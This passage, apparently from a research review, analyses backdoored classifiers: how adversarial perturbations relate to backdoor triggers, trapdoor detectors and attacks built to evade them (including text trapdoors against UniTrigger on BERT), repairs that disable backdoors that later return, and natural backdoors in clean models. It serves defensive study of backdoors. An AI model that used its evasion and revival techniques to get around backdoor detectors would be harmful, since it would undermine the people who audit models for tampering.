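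In the WaNet models, too, the number of images that reach the target class is a poor guide to how many perturbations use the backdoor. On CIFAR-100 at this poisoning rate, only 60 of the 3,200 images reached the target class, but their perturbations closely followed the backdoor direction. On CIFAR-10 at a rate of 10%, 1,203 images reached the target class, but their average score in the middle layers was only about 0.2. The scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so some of those perturbations probably used the backdoor and many did not.

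### Why the results differ

The CIFAR-10 experiments differ in several ways at once. The transformer averages for clean accuracy and trigger success exclude models whose trigger worked less than 90% of the time.

| | Mu and colleagues; Niu and colleagues | Abad and colleagues | Karayalçin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Pre-activation ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | ViT-B/16 transformer |
| Pretraining on ImageNet | None mentioned for CIFAR-10 | Yes | Not stated |
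| Clean accuracy | 94–95% | 79% | 95% on average |
| Trigger success | 99–100% | 60% (WaNet) to 97% (BadNets) | 98% on average |
| Classes in the datasets tested | 10, 43 and 200; ten ImageNet classes | 10 | 10, 100 and 200 |
| Attack budget | L2 and L-infinity; settings varied by backdoor | L-infinity, 8/255, 20 steps | L-infinity, 8/255, 5 steps |
| Target classes on CIFAR-10 | All ten | One | One |
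| Label counts for a clean model | Yes | No | No |
| WaNet images that reach the target | At least 40% | 1% | 38% |

The number of classes cannot explain the disagreement in the last row, since all the figures there come from CIFAR-10. The size limit alone cannot explain it either, because Abad and colleagues obtained 1% and Karayalçin and colleagues obtained 38%, both with a limit of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Architecture by itself is also an unlikely explanation. The two kinds of ResNet-18 are similar but gave opposite results, while the transformer, which works quite differently, gave a result close to the 40% that Mu and colleagues found.

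The strength of the backdoor is a more plausible explanation. Abad and colleagues' WaNet trigger worked on only 60% of images, compared with 99.5% for Mu and colleagues. In the transformers, WaNet's drift appeared only when the poisoning rate rose above 1%. Abad and colleagues also describe ordinary poisoning for WaNet, without the randomly warped images that Nguyen and Tran added to make a network learn the warp itself. The networks Abad and colleagues trained may therefore have learned a different and less accessible feature.

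The BadNets trigger worked on 97% of images but produced no drift, so a weak trigger does not explain the result. The size limit may matter here after all. The trigger is a 3 by 3 white square, which is far outside a limit of 8/255, and BadNets also produced little drift in the transformers beyond what "airplane" may attract anyway. Niu and colleagues report drift for BadNets, but they also tried L2 limits, which allow an attack to change a few pixels by a large amount.

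Low clean accuracy could also weaken the drift toward the backdoor's target class. A network that is right 79% of the time will tend to give more probability to classes that resemble the true one, such as "cat" for a dog, so those classes have more weight in PGD's gradient from the start. At 95% accuracy they have less of this advantage, and PGD is more likely to follow a steep path to the target class instead.

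Pretraining might contribute by giving the network strong general features before it sees the trigger. The number of steps might also matter, because PGD continues to raise the loss after an image crosses its first decision boundary, so the label after 20 steps may differ from the label after five. Recording the label at every step would show whether images pass through the target class or never enter it.

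None of these four studies varied trigger strength, clean accuracy, pretraining and number of steps one at a time. Karayalçin and colleagues came closest by changing the poisoning rate within one architecture. Their results suggest that trigger strength and visibility are important, but they did not test whether Abad and colleagues' network would show drift with a stronger WaNet backdoor. Retraining that network with a stronger backdoor, using each class as the target in turn, would separate the effect of the backdoor from any general tendency to avoid "airplane".

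### Starting from a triggered image

The experiment can also run in the opposite direction, starting from an image that carries the trigger and has the target label, and searching for any other label. If the trigger puts the image deep inside the target region, changing its label should take more work than changing the label of a clean image. Karayalçin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yin and colleagues in which PGD did need substantially more steps on triggered images, and the altered images often returned to their true class.

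Karayalçin and colleagues allowed PGD 15 steps on triggered images, compared with five on clean ones. They report that 20% to 50% of the triggered images returned to their true class on CIFAR-100. The upper end of that range depends on TrojanNN, for which their main results give 35% to 48% but their detailed counts give only 5% to 11%. For the other triggers, about 18% to 33% returned. The rates were much higher on CIFAR-10, at 60% to 71% for BadNets, Blended, WaNet and SSBA.

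These rates are far above what random wrong labels would give, but they could occur without a special link between adversarial attacks and backdoors. An image of a dog with a small patch in the corner still looks like a dog, so when the attack lowers the target class's score, "dog" is likely to have the highest remaining score. Many images would therefore return to their original class even if the perturbation did not affect the backdoor.

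In the late-layer features, perturbations of triggered images strongly oppose the backdoor direction for most triggers, with average scores often between −0.7 and −0.9. The score is usually almost as negative for images that end up in some other wrong class, which suggests that PGD first has to undo the trigger's effect, whichever label the image ends up with. Karayalçin and colleagues offer this to explain the extra steps.

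Scores from the last layers are weak evidence of a reversal, since any image that leaves the target class must lose features that support that label. The WaNet results on CIFAR-10 are stronger evidence because the reversal appears in an earlier layer. At layer 7, with a poisoning rate of 10%, the average score is −0.81 for triggered images that return to their true class and −0.75 for the rest. In the same model and layer, perturbations that move clean images into the target class score only 0.21. The backdoor is already active in a triggered image, so an attack has to cancel it. Attacks on clean images have other ways to reach a wrong label.

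### Adding a universal perturbation to a triggered image

The same resistance can help a defender identify triggered inputs. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, computed one untargeted UAP from 300 clean images and added it to each incoming image. If the label changed, they treated the image as clean. If it stayed the same, they flagged the image as triggered and took its label to be the target class. The test needs only two predictions per image.

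They tried it on three backdoored networks with patch triggers:

| Images | Triggered images that keep their label | Clean images that change label |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.6% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 89.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.9% | 98.9% |

When Xue and colleagues made the trigger between 50% and 80% transparent, more than 95% of triggered images kept their label. On the two sets of colour images, more than 98% kept it for patches from 2 by 2 to 6 by 6 pixels. These triggers were all fixed patterns, so the results do not show that the test works for a warp or for triggers that differ from image to image.

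Perturbations computed separately for each image worked less well than UAPs. With PGD, the share of triggered images that kept their label fell to 91.5% on the worst dataset, and with DeepFool, another per-image attack, it fell to 65.2%. Xue and colleagues argue that a per-image search starting from a triggered image is optimized to remove the target label, so it concentrates on the trigger. In their account, a UAP computed from clean images disturbs the features that identify ordinary objects and mostly leaves the trigger intact.

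The results also fit another explanation, in which the UAP pushes images into the target class. A triggered image would keep its label because the trigger and the UAP both push it towards that class. Clean images from the target class would keep their labels too, and the test would wrongly flag them. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, 9.3% and 10.2% of clean images kept their labels, close to the 10% that belong to each class. On the traffic signs, 1.2% kept their labels, while an average class contains about 2% of the images.

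We would expect this pattern if the UAP sent nearly everything to a single class, but that class need not be the backdoor's target. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a UAP for a clean network also moved most images to a few dominant labels. Xue and colleagues report how often the labels changed, but not which labels the clean images received. Those labels would show whether the trigger merely withstood the UAP or both led to the same class.

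## Adding and removing the shortcut on purpose

Most comparisons so far involve models that differ in several ways at once. An experimenter can test the cause more directly by planting a shortcut and checking whether attacks begin to use it, or by repairing a backdoored model and checking which attacks stop working. Researchers have done both, but mainly to build defences, so they often left out controls needed to show cause.

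### Planting a trapdoor

Shan and colleagues planted trapdoors in classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 photographs and faces. To protect one label t, they blended random noise at 10% strength into a 6 by 6 square in the bottom right corner of some training images. They then trained the network to minimise

loss(F(x), y) + λ · loss(F(x + Δ), t)

where F is the network's output, y is the correct label, Δ is the trapdoor pattern, and λ sets the balance between accuracy on ordinary images and the pattern's link to t. The finished trapdoors worked on more than 97% of test images.

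The detector compares each input's features with the trapdoor's signature, the average features of images that carry the pattern. Shan and colleagues set the similarity threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 5% of clean images.

They then aimed six attacks at the protected label. FGSM is like PGD with a single gradient step. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduces the perturbation's size and the loss together, and Elastic Net is a variant that penalises both the L1 and L2 norms. BPDA substitutes a smooth approximation for any part of the network that has no usable gradient, and SPSA estimates slopes from small random changes. The detector caught the following shares of attacks, averaged over the protected labels:

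| Attack | Digits | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 95.0% | 96.3% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Elastic Net | 96.7% | 100% | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BPDA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SPSA | 100% | 93.8% | 100% | 96.8% |
| FGSM | 100% | 100% | 96.4% | 97.0% |

With a stricter threshold that wrongly flagged only 2% of clean images, the detector still caught more than 89% of attacks. Shan and colleagues also gave every label its own trapdoor, for a total of 1,283 in the face model. The detector then caught at least 94% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most about one percentage point.

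All the attacks were targeted, so these results concern how a perturbation reaches a chosen class, not whether untargeted attacks tend to reach that class. The trapdoor was also a favourable case because its pattern was faint enough for an attack with a tight limit on perturbation size to imitate.

The trapdoor also didn't noticeably change how often the attacks succeeded. Nearly all of them reached the chosen label more than 90% of the time on the trapdoored networks, and about as often on networks without trapdoors. If the trapdoor had an effect, it redirected attacks that would have succeeded anyway.

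To check for redirection, Shan and colleagues ran the same attacks on a traffic-sign network with no trapdoor. In that network, attacked images were not clearly more similar than ordinary images to images with the trapdoor pattern. But attacked and patterned images usually get different labels from the clean network and the same label from the trapdoored one. The shared label could account for some of their similarity in the trapdoored network's late layers, so this comparison may exaggerate the trapdoor's effect.

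This objection applies less to signatures from earlier layers. The traffic-sign network had six convolutional layers, and signatures from any layer after the second detected more than 96% of Carlini and Wagner's attacks. The attacked inputs therefore resemble the trapdoor well before the network computes a label, which is good evidence that the perturbations used the planted shortcut.

Shan and colleagues also computed perturbations on the original clean networks and applied them to the trapdoored versions. They concluded that the trapdoor had greatly changed which perturbations work, because at most 3% reached the intended label. However, targeted perturbations often transfer poorly between separately trained networks, and the paper gives no transfer rate between two clean networks for comparison.

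### Attacks that avoid the trapdoor

*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) reduced the baseline defence's detection rate to 0% while keeping perturbations within the original size limits. The detector's AUC fell to 0.02, which means that the attacked image resembled the trapdoor more than the clean image did in only 2% of pairs. The attacks therefore reached the target label with features that were typically less like the trapdoor's than those of clean images.

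Shan and colleagues, working with Carlini, tested two attacks that look for a perturbation that produces the target label while keeping the image's features away from the trapdoor's signature. One assumes that the attacker knows the signature. The other estimates it by running ordinary attacks on many images and finding what their features have in common, which works because ordinary attacks tend to converge on the trapdoor.

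When the attacker knew the signature, nearly 90% of attacks on the digit model succeeded without detection. Shan and colleagues reduced this rate to about 40% by comparing only a random 5% of the neurons each time. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) later reported attacks that evaded the detector on CIFAR-10, and Shan and colleagues confirmed the result.

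Attacks therefore tend to follow a planted route when nothing discourages them, but planting the trapdoor left other routes to the same class open within the same size limit. A successful targeted attack on a backdoored model does not by itself show that the attack used the backdoor.

### Trapdoors in text classifiers

The attacks Shan and colleagues studied computed a separate perturbation for each image. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) applied the idea to text, as a defense against a universal attack called UniTrigger. UniTrigger searches for one short phrase that changes a classifier's label when added to almost any text. On a set of movie reviews, a two-word phrase reduced one network's accuracy on the attacked class to below 2%.

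DARCY chooses trapdoor words to protect each label, adds them to training texts from the other classes and gives those texts the protected label. For example, it might teach the classifier that any review containing "queen gambit" is positive. A second, smaller network reads the output of the classifier's last layer and estimates whether a text contains a universal phrase. This network can detect phrases that are close to the trapdoor words but don't match them exactly.

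Against attackers who did not know about the trapdoors, the detector's AUC was about 0.99 in most tests, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean texts on average. Le and colleagues then tested attackers who skip the 20 most effective candidate words at each step of the search. The table gives the share of these attacks that each detector caught on the language model BERT, with the false-positive rate in brackets. The last column is for a detector that plants no trapdoors. It runs UniTrigger on the defender's own model several times and learns to recognise the resulting phrases.

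| Texts | One trapdoor per label | Five trapdoors per label | No trapdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 50.7% (3.9%) | 85.3% (4.0%) | 95.2% (4.1%) |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 41.0% (6.1%) | 100% (6.2%) | 94.0% (6.2%) |
| Sentiment of sentences | 1.6% (1.6%) | 89.4% (1.6%) | 82.5% (1.7%) |
| News topics | 40.7% (0.1%) | 94.0% (0.1%) | 84.0% (0.1%) |

A single trapdoor caught at most half of these attacks. The planted words were evidently among the search's top candidates, and when attackers skipped those, the search often found phrases that the detector did not recognise. With five trapdoors, the phrases it found instead were often trapdoors too.

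The last column complicates the causal argument because UniTrigger's phrases were predictable enough to detect even in models without a planted shortcut. A high detection rate therefore does not by itself show that planting the shortcut attracted the search. DARCY's advantage was clearest on recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word. On the sentiment task, DARCY with five trapdoors caught 89% of attacks on these networks, compared with 36% for the detector without trapdoors.

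As with images, the defence depended on secrecy. When attackers could use the detector in their search, detection fell sharply no matter how many trapdoors the model contained.

### Repairing a model with adversarial images

The opposite intervention is to remove the shortcut from a backdoored model. If adversarial perturbations and the trigger rely on the same features, training the model to resist the perturbations should also disable the trigger, even though the defender has never seen it.

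Mu and colleagues built Progressive Backdoor Erasing on this reasoning. They compute an untargeted adversarial version of each image in a small clean set, about 5% the size of the training set, and fine-tune the model on these images with their correct labels. They then fine-tune it on the unaltered images to restore its accuracy. The table compares the trigger's success after this repair with its success after fine-tuning on clean images alone, for a selection of their models:

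| Images and trigger | Before repair | Clean images alone | With adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 100% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 100% | 11.3% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Input-Aware | 99.2% | 8.8% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 99.5% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Traffic signs, Blended | 99.9% | 40.1% | 1.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BadNets | 99.9% | 99.3% | 1.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Blended | 99.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
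| Tiny-ImageNet, WaNet | 99.9% | 77.5% | 5.3% |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor effect by itself, so the low final figures there are little evidence that adversarial images help. The BadNets and WaNet results on Tiny-ImageNet are much more informative, because ordinary fine-tuning left both backdoors largely intact and fine-tuning with adversarial images nearly eliminated them.

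Mu and colleagues also designed a version for defenders who have only the poisoned training data. It repairs the model using a random sample of that data, then ranks all the training images by how similar the original and repaired models' scores are. Scores should change most for poisoned images, so it repeats the repair with the images whose scores changed least. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the BadNets trigger's success rate to 11.3% and that of the other four triggers they tested to below 2%.

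Wei reasons that many adversarial images are irrelevant to the backdoor. If a triggered image still fools the repaired model, both the original and repaired models must give it the same wrong label. Shared Adversarial Unlearning therefore searches for perturbations that lead both models to the same wrong label. It then fine-tunes the repaired model to minimise

−log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the repaired model gives to the original model's wrong label. A separate term keeps the model accurate on clean images. The perturbed image does not have to regain its correct label, as it does in Mu and colleagues' method. Any label other than the backdoored model's choice will do.

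With this looser goal, a repair can disable the trigger without restoring the correct labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, the repair reduced the Blended trigger's success rate from 99.7% to 0.1%, but the repaired model classified only 25% of triggered images correctly, compared with 50% of clean images.

Wei also compared the method with I-BAU, an earlier repair method that fine-tunes a model to resist universal adversarial perturbations:

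| Images and trigger | Before repair | I-BAU (universal) | Wei (per image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 95.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 99.9% | 14.0% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Input-Aware | 98.3% | 63.4% | 1.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BadNets | 100% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Blended | 99.7% | 93.0% | 0.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Input-Aware | 98.9% | 56.1% | 0.3% |

The CIFAR-10 results fit the idea that a universal perturbation can stand in for a fixed patch but not for a trigger that changes with every image. The Tiny-ImageNet results do not fit this pattern, because I-BAU failed on the fixed patch as well. Its failures may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of the search as to the kind of trigger.

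### What a successful repair can show

These repairs suggest that perturbations and triggers share a mechanism, because training against one disables the other. But fine-tuning on adversarial images changes the whole network, which might destroy a backdoor that depends on a few unusual features even if the perturbations never used those features. Repeating the repair with equally large perturbations computed on a clean network would help separate the two explanations. If those perturbations removed the backdoor just as well, resemblance to the trigger could not be the reason.

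Wei reports one failure that seems to support a shared mechanism. The repair did not remove WaNet on Tiny-ImageNet, where the trigger's largest change to any pixel value averages 0.348, well above the repair's 0.2 limit on perturbations. It worked on CIFAR-10, where the average is 0.172. Wei infers that this kind of repair may fail when the trigger lies outside the permitted set of perturbations.

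The BadNets results do not fit that explanation. A white patch can change a dark pixel by nearly 1, about five times the limit, yet the repair almost eliminated the BadNets backdoor on both datasets. Perhaps the networks had learned to respond to a much fainter patch, as Xiang and colleagues' networks did with their chessboards, so a perturbation could activate the backdoor without reproducing the full trigger. The size of the trigger is not enough to predict whether the repair will work.

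In *Neural Polarizer*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues leave the backdoored network unchanged and insert one small linear layer, which they train to filter out the effect of adversarial perturbations. They found that targeted perturbations were better substitutes for the unknown trigger than untargeted ones. One would expect this if untargeted attacks often miss the backdoor, as they did in several of the label counts.

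### Attacks that still work after repair

Abad and colleagues tested whether a backdoor can outlast the repair that disables its trigger. Their feature-guided attack changes an image x′ step by step, within a size limit, to maximise

−loss(f(x′), t) + β · φ(x′)·d

The first term favours the target label t. The second term, weighted by β, rewards features φ(x′) that lie far along the backdoor direction d.

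They applied it to CIFAR-10 networks after two kinds of repair, BAN and NAD. BAN fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, on the theory that this exposes the neurons behind a backdoor. NAD fine-tunes the model to match the attention maps of a clean teacher network, which show where in the image each layer responds most.

| Trigger | Guided attack before repair | Trigger after BAN | Guided attack after BAN | Trigger after NAD | Guided attack after NAD |
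|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8% | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended | 99.5% | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 100% | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 92.4% | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

After repair, most of the triggers' success rates are close to the 10% that Abad and colleagues found when they applied the triggers to clean networks. The guided attack still succeeded on 63% to 87% of images, and they conclude that the repairs left the backdoor in place.

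That conclusion needs a baseline, because targeted attacks also work on clean models. Abad and colleagues report testing their clean networks only with the original triggers, not with guided or targeted attacks. They also report no attacks on the repaired networks aimed at the other nine classes. Shan and colleagues' targeted attacks on clean networks reached their chosen labels more than 90% of the time in most cases, so 63% to 87% is not high by comparison, although the size limits may have differed.

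The size limit for the attacks on repaired networks is also unclear. Abad and colleagues give 32/255 for the guided attack in their main text and 8/255 as the default in their appendix. At the larger limit, an attack can change every pixel value by an eighth of its full range, which makes success on an ordinary network even less surprising.

If the same attack succeeded on 99% of images in a clean network, the repaired networks would be harder to attack than normal, and the results would give no sign of a surviving backdoor. If it succeeded on only 30%, the results would be strong evidence that something had survived. Attacks towards the other nine classes would also be a useful comparison, since a surviving backdoor should make its own target easier to reach than the rest.

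Other results in the same work add to the doubt. Before any repair, Abad and colleagues also ran an ordinary targeted PGD attack, with no term for the backdoor direction. At the 32/255 limit, it did at least as well as the guided attack in all 12 ResNet-18 comparisons across three datasets and four triggers. The guided attack moved features further along the backdoor direction but was no more successful. Abad and colleagues take the similar success rates as a sign that the backdoor region is large enough for different searches to find. The rates would also be similar if movement along that direction contributed little to either attack.

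The strength of the backdoor also did not predict how easily targeted PGD reached its class:

| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Trigger's own success | Targeted PGD, limit 8/255 | Targeted PGD, limit 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97% | 98% | 99.9% |
| Blended | 84% | 97% | 99.7% |
| WaNet | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Input-Aware | 88% | 22% | 93.6% |

WaNet was the weakest backdoor, but PGD reached its target class from almost every image. The Input-Aware trigger worked much more often than WaNet's, yet PGD at the smaller limit reached its target class from only 22% of images. These four networks provide no evidence that a stronger backdoor makes its target class easier to reach within a small L-infinity limit.

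A high score along the backdoor direction d does not show that the attack depends on d either, because the attack optimizes that score directly. The attacked image might get the target label because of ordinary features of the class, even if it also moved along d. A more direct test would remove the component along d from the attacked image's features and check whether the image keeps the target label. If it does, the attack did not depend on d.

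Abad and colleagues also tried to repair the CIFAR-10 networks by fine-tuning them on images with the guided attack's patterns and correct labels, but the patterns still worked at least 95% of the time for BadNets, Blended and WaNet. Mu and colleagues and Wei had success with their repairs, but they judged them by the original trigger. These results are compatible because a network can stop responding to its trigger and still be as vulnerable to new targeted attacks as any ordinary network.

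### Backdoors that return after retraining

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, provide better evidence that backdoors survive repair, because they also tested clean models. They took models repaired with five existing methods and fine-tuned them for five passes over 1,000 mostly clean images. This set contained less than 1% as many triggered images as the original poisoned data, or fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate.

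All the repaired models quickly relearned the backdoor when retrained. Two of the strongest repair methods, ANP and FST, had reduced the triggers' success rate to very low levels, but retraining raised it to about 82% and 85% on average. Clean models given the same retraining did not learn the backdoor, so the repaired models must have kept something from the original poisoning that made the trigger easy to relearn.

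Min and colleagues next tried to reactivate the backdoor without changing the repaired model's weights. They trained a small network to generate a perturbation for each image, limited to 16/255, that would make the repaired model's output on the perturbed image match the retrained model's output on the original. Their first version also worked on clean models, so they suspected that it had found ordinary adversarial perturbations. Abad and colleagues' results may have the same explanation.

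To exclude such perturbations, Min and colleagues added a penalty for fooling a model they had repaired using the true trigger. The revised attack raised success on triggered images by an average of 66 percentage points, but rarely worked on clean models or on images without the trigger. The penalty is designed to favour this outcome, but the training did not include the clean models, so their resistance is still meaningful evidence.

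This supports a narrower conclusion than the one Abad and colleagues draw. The perturbation revives the model's response to a trigger already in the image, so the repair had suppressed that response without fully erasing it. This does not show that a different pattern can activate the surviving backdoor on its own.

The retraining experiment also gives evidence about how closely a defender needs to reconstruct a trigger. One of the five repair methods, BTI-DBF, fine-tunes the model on reconstructed triggers with correct labels. It disabled the backdoor, but retraining restored it. When Min and colleagues used the true triggers in the same way, in ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate, the average attack success rate was 1.3% after repair and only 2.2% after retraining.

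To explain the difference, they blended the weights of each repaired model with those of its backdoored original. For most repair methods, the trigger's success rate had risen above 20% by the time the original made up somewhat more than half of the blend. After repair with the true trigger, the rate stayed at or below 2% until the original made up about 80%. The usual repairs had evidently stopped soon after the trigger ceased to work, leaving the weights close to those of a model with a working backdoor.

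Min and colleagues used this finding to improve repair with reconstructed triggers. At each step, their method computes the gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model, where the backdoor is stronger, and uses that gradient to update the repaired model. This moves the weights further from those of the backdoored model. In the same group of CIFAR-10 networks, the triggers' average success rate was 2.2% after repair and 4.6% after retraining. A repair that uses an imperfect copy of the trigger can therefore last if training moves the model far enough.

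Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned models on inputs containing the true trigger, with correct labels, and their guided attack often remained highly effective. Min and colleagues found that nearly the same repair made the backdoor hard to restore in their networks. The two studies used different networks and training, so their results may not both hold for the same model. If both do, the guided attack can succeed when little of the original backdoor remains, so its success is a poor measure of whether a repair has worked.

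## Clean models that also have easily reached classes

A short distance to a class indicates a backdoor only if clean models rarely have a class that is just as easy to reach. Several of the repair experiments had no clean model for comparison, but other researchers have searched clean models and found many small perturbations that move inputs into a particular class.

### Dominant labels

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their untargeted universal adversarial perturbation sent most images to a few dominant labels in GoogLeNet, a clean ImageNet network. They drew a graph with a point for each class and an arrow from class i to class j if the perturbation sent most images of i to j. The graph split into separate groups, and nearly all the arrows in each group pointed to the same label.

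They suggest that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, but they did not measure those regions. Size also would not fully explain why these labels dominate, since a large region can still be far from most images.

They have better evidence on why one perturbation works for so many images. For another network, CaffeNet, they computed the smallest perturbation that changed each image's label. Its direction shows how the decision boundary is oriented near that image. Most of these directions lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, so the boundary's orientations near different images are related. A random perturbation with an L2 length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of a typical image, changed 10% of the labels. One of the same length within the subspace's 100 main directions changed 38%, and the UAP changed 85%.

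Even without a backdoor, a perturbation that moves one image across the decision boundary tends to move many others across too. The effect also transfers between networks. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) computed for VGG-19 changed more than half of the predicted labels on each of the five other networks. This suggests that the networks share a cause, such as their training data, and later work on targeted patterns supports this explanation.

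Dominant labels do not necessarily cause false alarms. Trigger inversion requires a single class to receive nearly all the images, but in GoogLeNet, images from different groups of classes moved to different labels. Several close clean classes may also hide a real target class by making the distances more variable.

### Natural backdoors in downloaded models

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 clean models from public collections for triggers of the same kinds as those in 20 published backdoor attacks. The models were 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyse computer programs. They use the term "natural backdoor" broadly, for any fixed transformation that sends most inputs to a chosen class while leaving the original recognisable to people.

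For images, they accepted a trigger only if it was no larger than the attacker's. They measured size by the number of changed pixels for a patch, the largest change to any pixel for a blend, and a distance between image features for a colour filter.

All 56 models had at least one natural backdoor, and the search found 315 in total. Neural Cleanse found 24 in the same models, and the most successful older scanner found 65, all patches. The table gives results for 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks. For each network, Tao and colleagues tried five or six target classes and kept the highest success rate.

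| Kind of trigger | Average success | Range over the 20 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Composite (half of another picture) | 99.95% | 99.9–100% |
| Invisible (faint change made by a network) | 95.5% | 73–99.6% |
| Patch | 88.3% | 76–96% |
| Blend | 86.4% | 61–99.9% |
| Instagram-style filter | 68.0% | 30–94% |
| Input-Aware | 57.7% | 37–82% |
| WaNet | 31.5% | 19–46% |

These rates are slightly too high because they include images that already belonged to the target class, about 10% of the total. The composite result is unsurprising, because replacing half of a picture with part of an airplane adds real evidence for the class "airplane". WaNet has no natural counterpart, which Tao and colleagues attribute to the absence of such warps in real photographs. The patch and blend results are the most relevant to universal distance, because those triggers add the same pattern to every image.

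Some of the natural triggers were very small. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, made a clean ImageNet network assign 94% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. Tao and colleagues show a poisoned ImageNet network with a larger trigger, about 48 by 48 pixels, or 4.6% of the image. These sizes contradict the intuition that triggers are small and adversarial patches for clean models are large.

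However, it does not rule out a gap between target classes and clean ones. Tao and colleagues compared natural triggers with the patterns attackers chose, but the smallest pattern that reaches a target class can be much smaller than the attacker's. This happened in Xiang and colleagues' experiment with strong chessboard triggers. A direct test would use the same search to find the smallest pattern for every class in clean and poisoned versions of the same network.

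To investigate the cause, Tao and colleagues computed patterns that worked on three clean CIFAR-10 networks at once, then applied them to five other networks with different architectures. Most of the patterns worked on more than 70% of images, and the weakest worked on around half of the images in some networks. They conclude that the networks had picked up the same superficial features from the training images. This fits the transfer of UAPs between ImageNet networks. However, all eight CIFAR-10 networks were convolutional, so their similar designs may have contributed to the result.

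Natural triggers also differ from planted ones under STRIP, a defence that blends an incoming image with many clean ones and checks whether its label stays the same. The label often stays the same with a planted trigger, but it mostly changed with natural patches that worked on every class, so STRIP kept its miss rate below 20% in only three of 20 ImageNet networks. Tao and colleagues reason that these patches use features the network also finds in ordinary images, so the clean images interfere with the patch when they are blended in. If so, a natural and a planted shortcut could be equally short but differ in how strongly they override the rest of the image.

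### Natural vulnerabilities in the TrojAI tests

TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, ran a series of rounds in which several teams tried to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), investigates whether short natural routes caused the teams' false alarms. It mostly calls these routes "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that someone intended to tamper with the model.

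They first picked out the clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged. In nine of the 12 rounds they examined, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. The other three rounds had only one or two such models each, so they left those rounds out. For each training setting, they then compared the set of misjudged models with thousands of equally large random sets of clean models.

In several rounds, the misjudged models had undergone stronger adversarial training (training on adversarial inputs with correct labels). Training data also stood out in some rounds. In round 5, which tested text classifiers, half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in the round. But neither pattern appeared in every round. Reese and colleagues also tested many settings separately, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, so a few would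 stand out by chance.

Reese and colleagues next optimised adversarial patches for both clean and backdoored traffic-sign models from round 11. They tried three patch sizes, on the sign and in the background. The triggers in the backdoored models were either small polygons on the sign or colour filters. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of its area, about the same as the polygon triggers.

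Success rates were similar for clean and backdoored models, except that some small patches on the sign worked unusually well in backdoored models. Reese and colleagues examined the ones that worked more than 80% of the time. When the patch started from a class for which the attacker had planted a trigger, it led to that trigger's target in 73% of cases, and most of these patches looked like the trigger. When they excluded the patches related to planted triggers, the difference between clean and backdoored models disappeared. None of the remaining small patches on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

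This is good evidence that the search found the planted shortcuts, and that these clean models had no equally reliable patch of the same size and position. It doesn't show whether natural vulnerabilities cause false alarms, because round 11 had only one misjudged clean model out of 108. Repeating the patch attacks in a round with many false alarms would be a better test. Reese and colleagues leave the link between vulnerability and false alarms to future work.

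The result is also less alarming than the tiny patch Tao and colleagues found. They could place their patch wherever it worked, while the TrojAI patches had to fit on the sign. The TrojAI models had also received adversarial training of varying strength, which may have made small patches less effective.

### Triggers that work before any poisoning

If a trigger already works on a clean model, its success after poisoning is little evidence that training created a shortcut. *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) reports this problem in earlier attacks on knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". The attacker plants a backdoor in the teacher and hopes the student inherits it. Some of these attacks optimise the trigger much like a targeted UAP.

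Wang and Zhao rebuilt the backdoor attack ADBA and tested its trigger on models without a backdoor. On a clean CIFAR-10 teacher, the trigger sent 94.4% of images from other classes to the target class, compared with 97.6% after the attack had planted the backdoor. It also worked on 85% to 97% of images in clean students never exposed to the attack. On a set of 50 ImageNet classes, though, it sent only about 1% of images to the target class in clean models. There the attack did change the teacher, but it also cut the teacher's accuracy from 74% to 27%.

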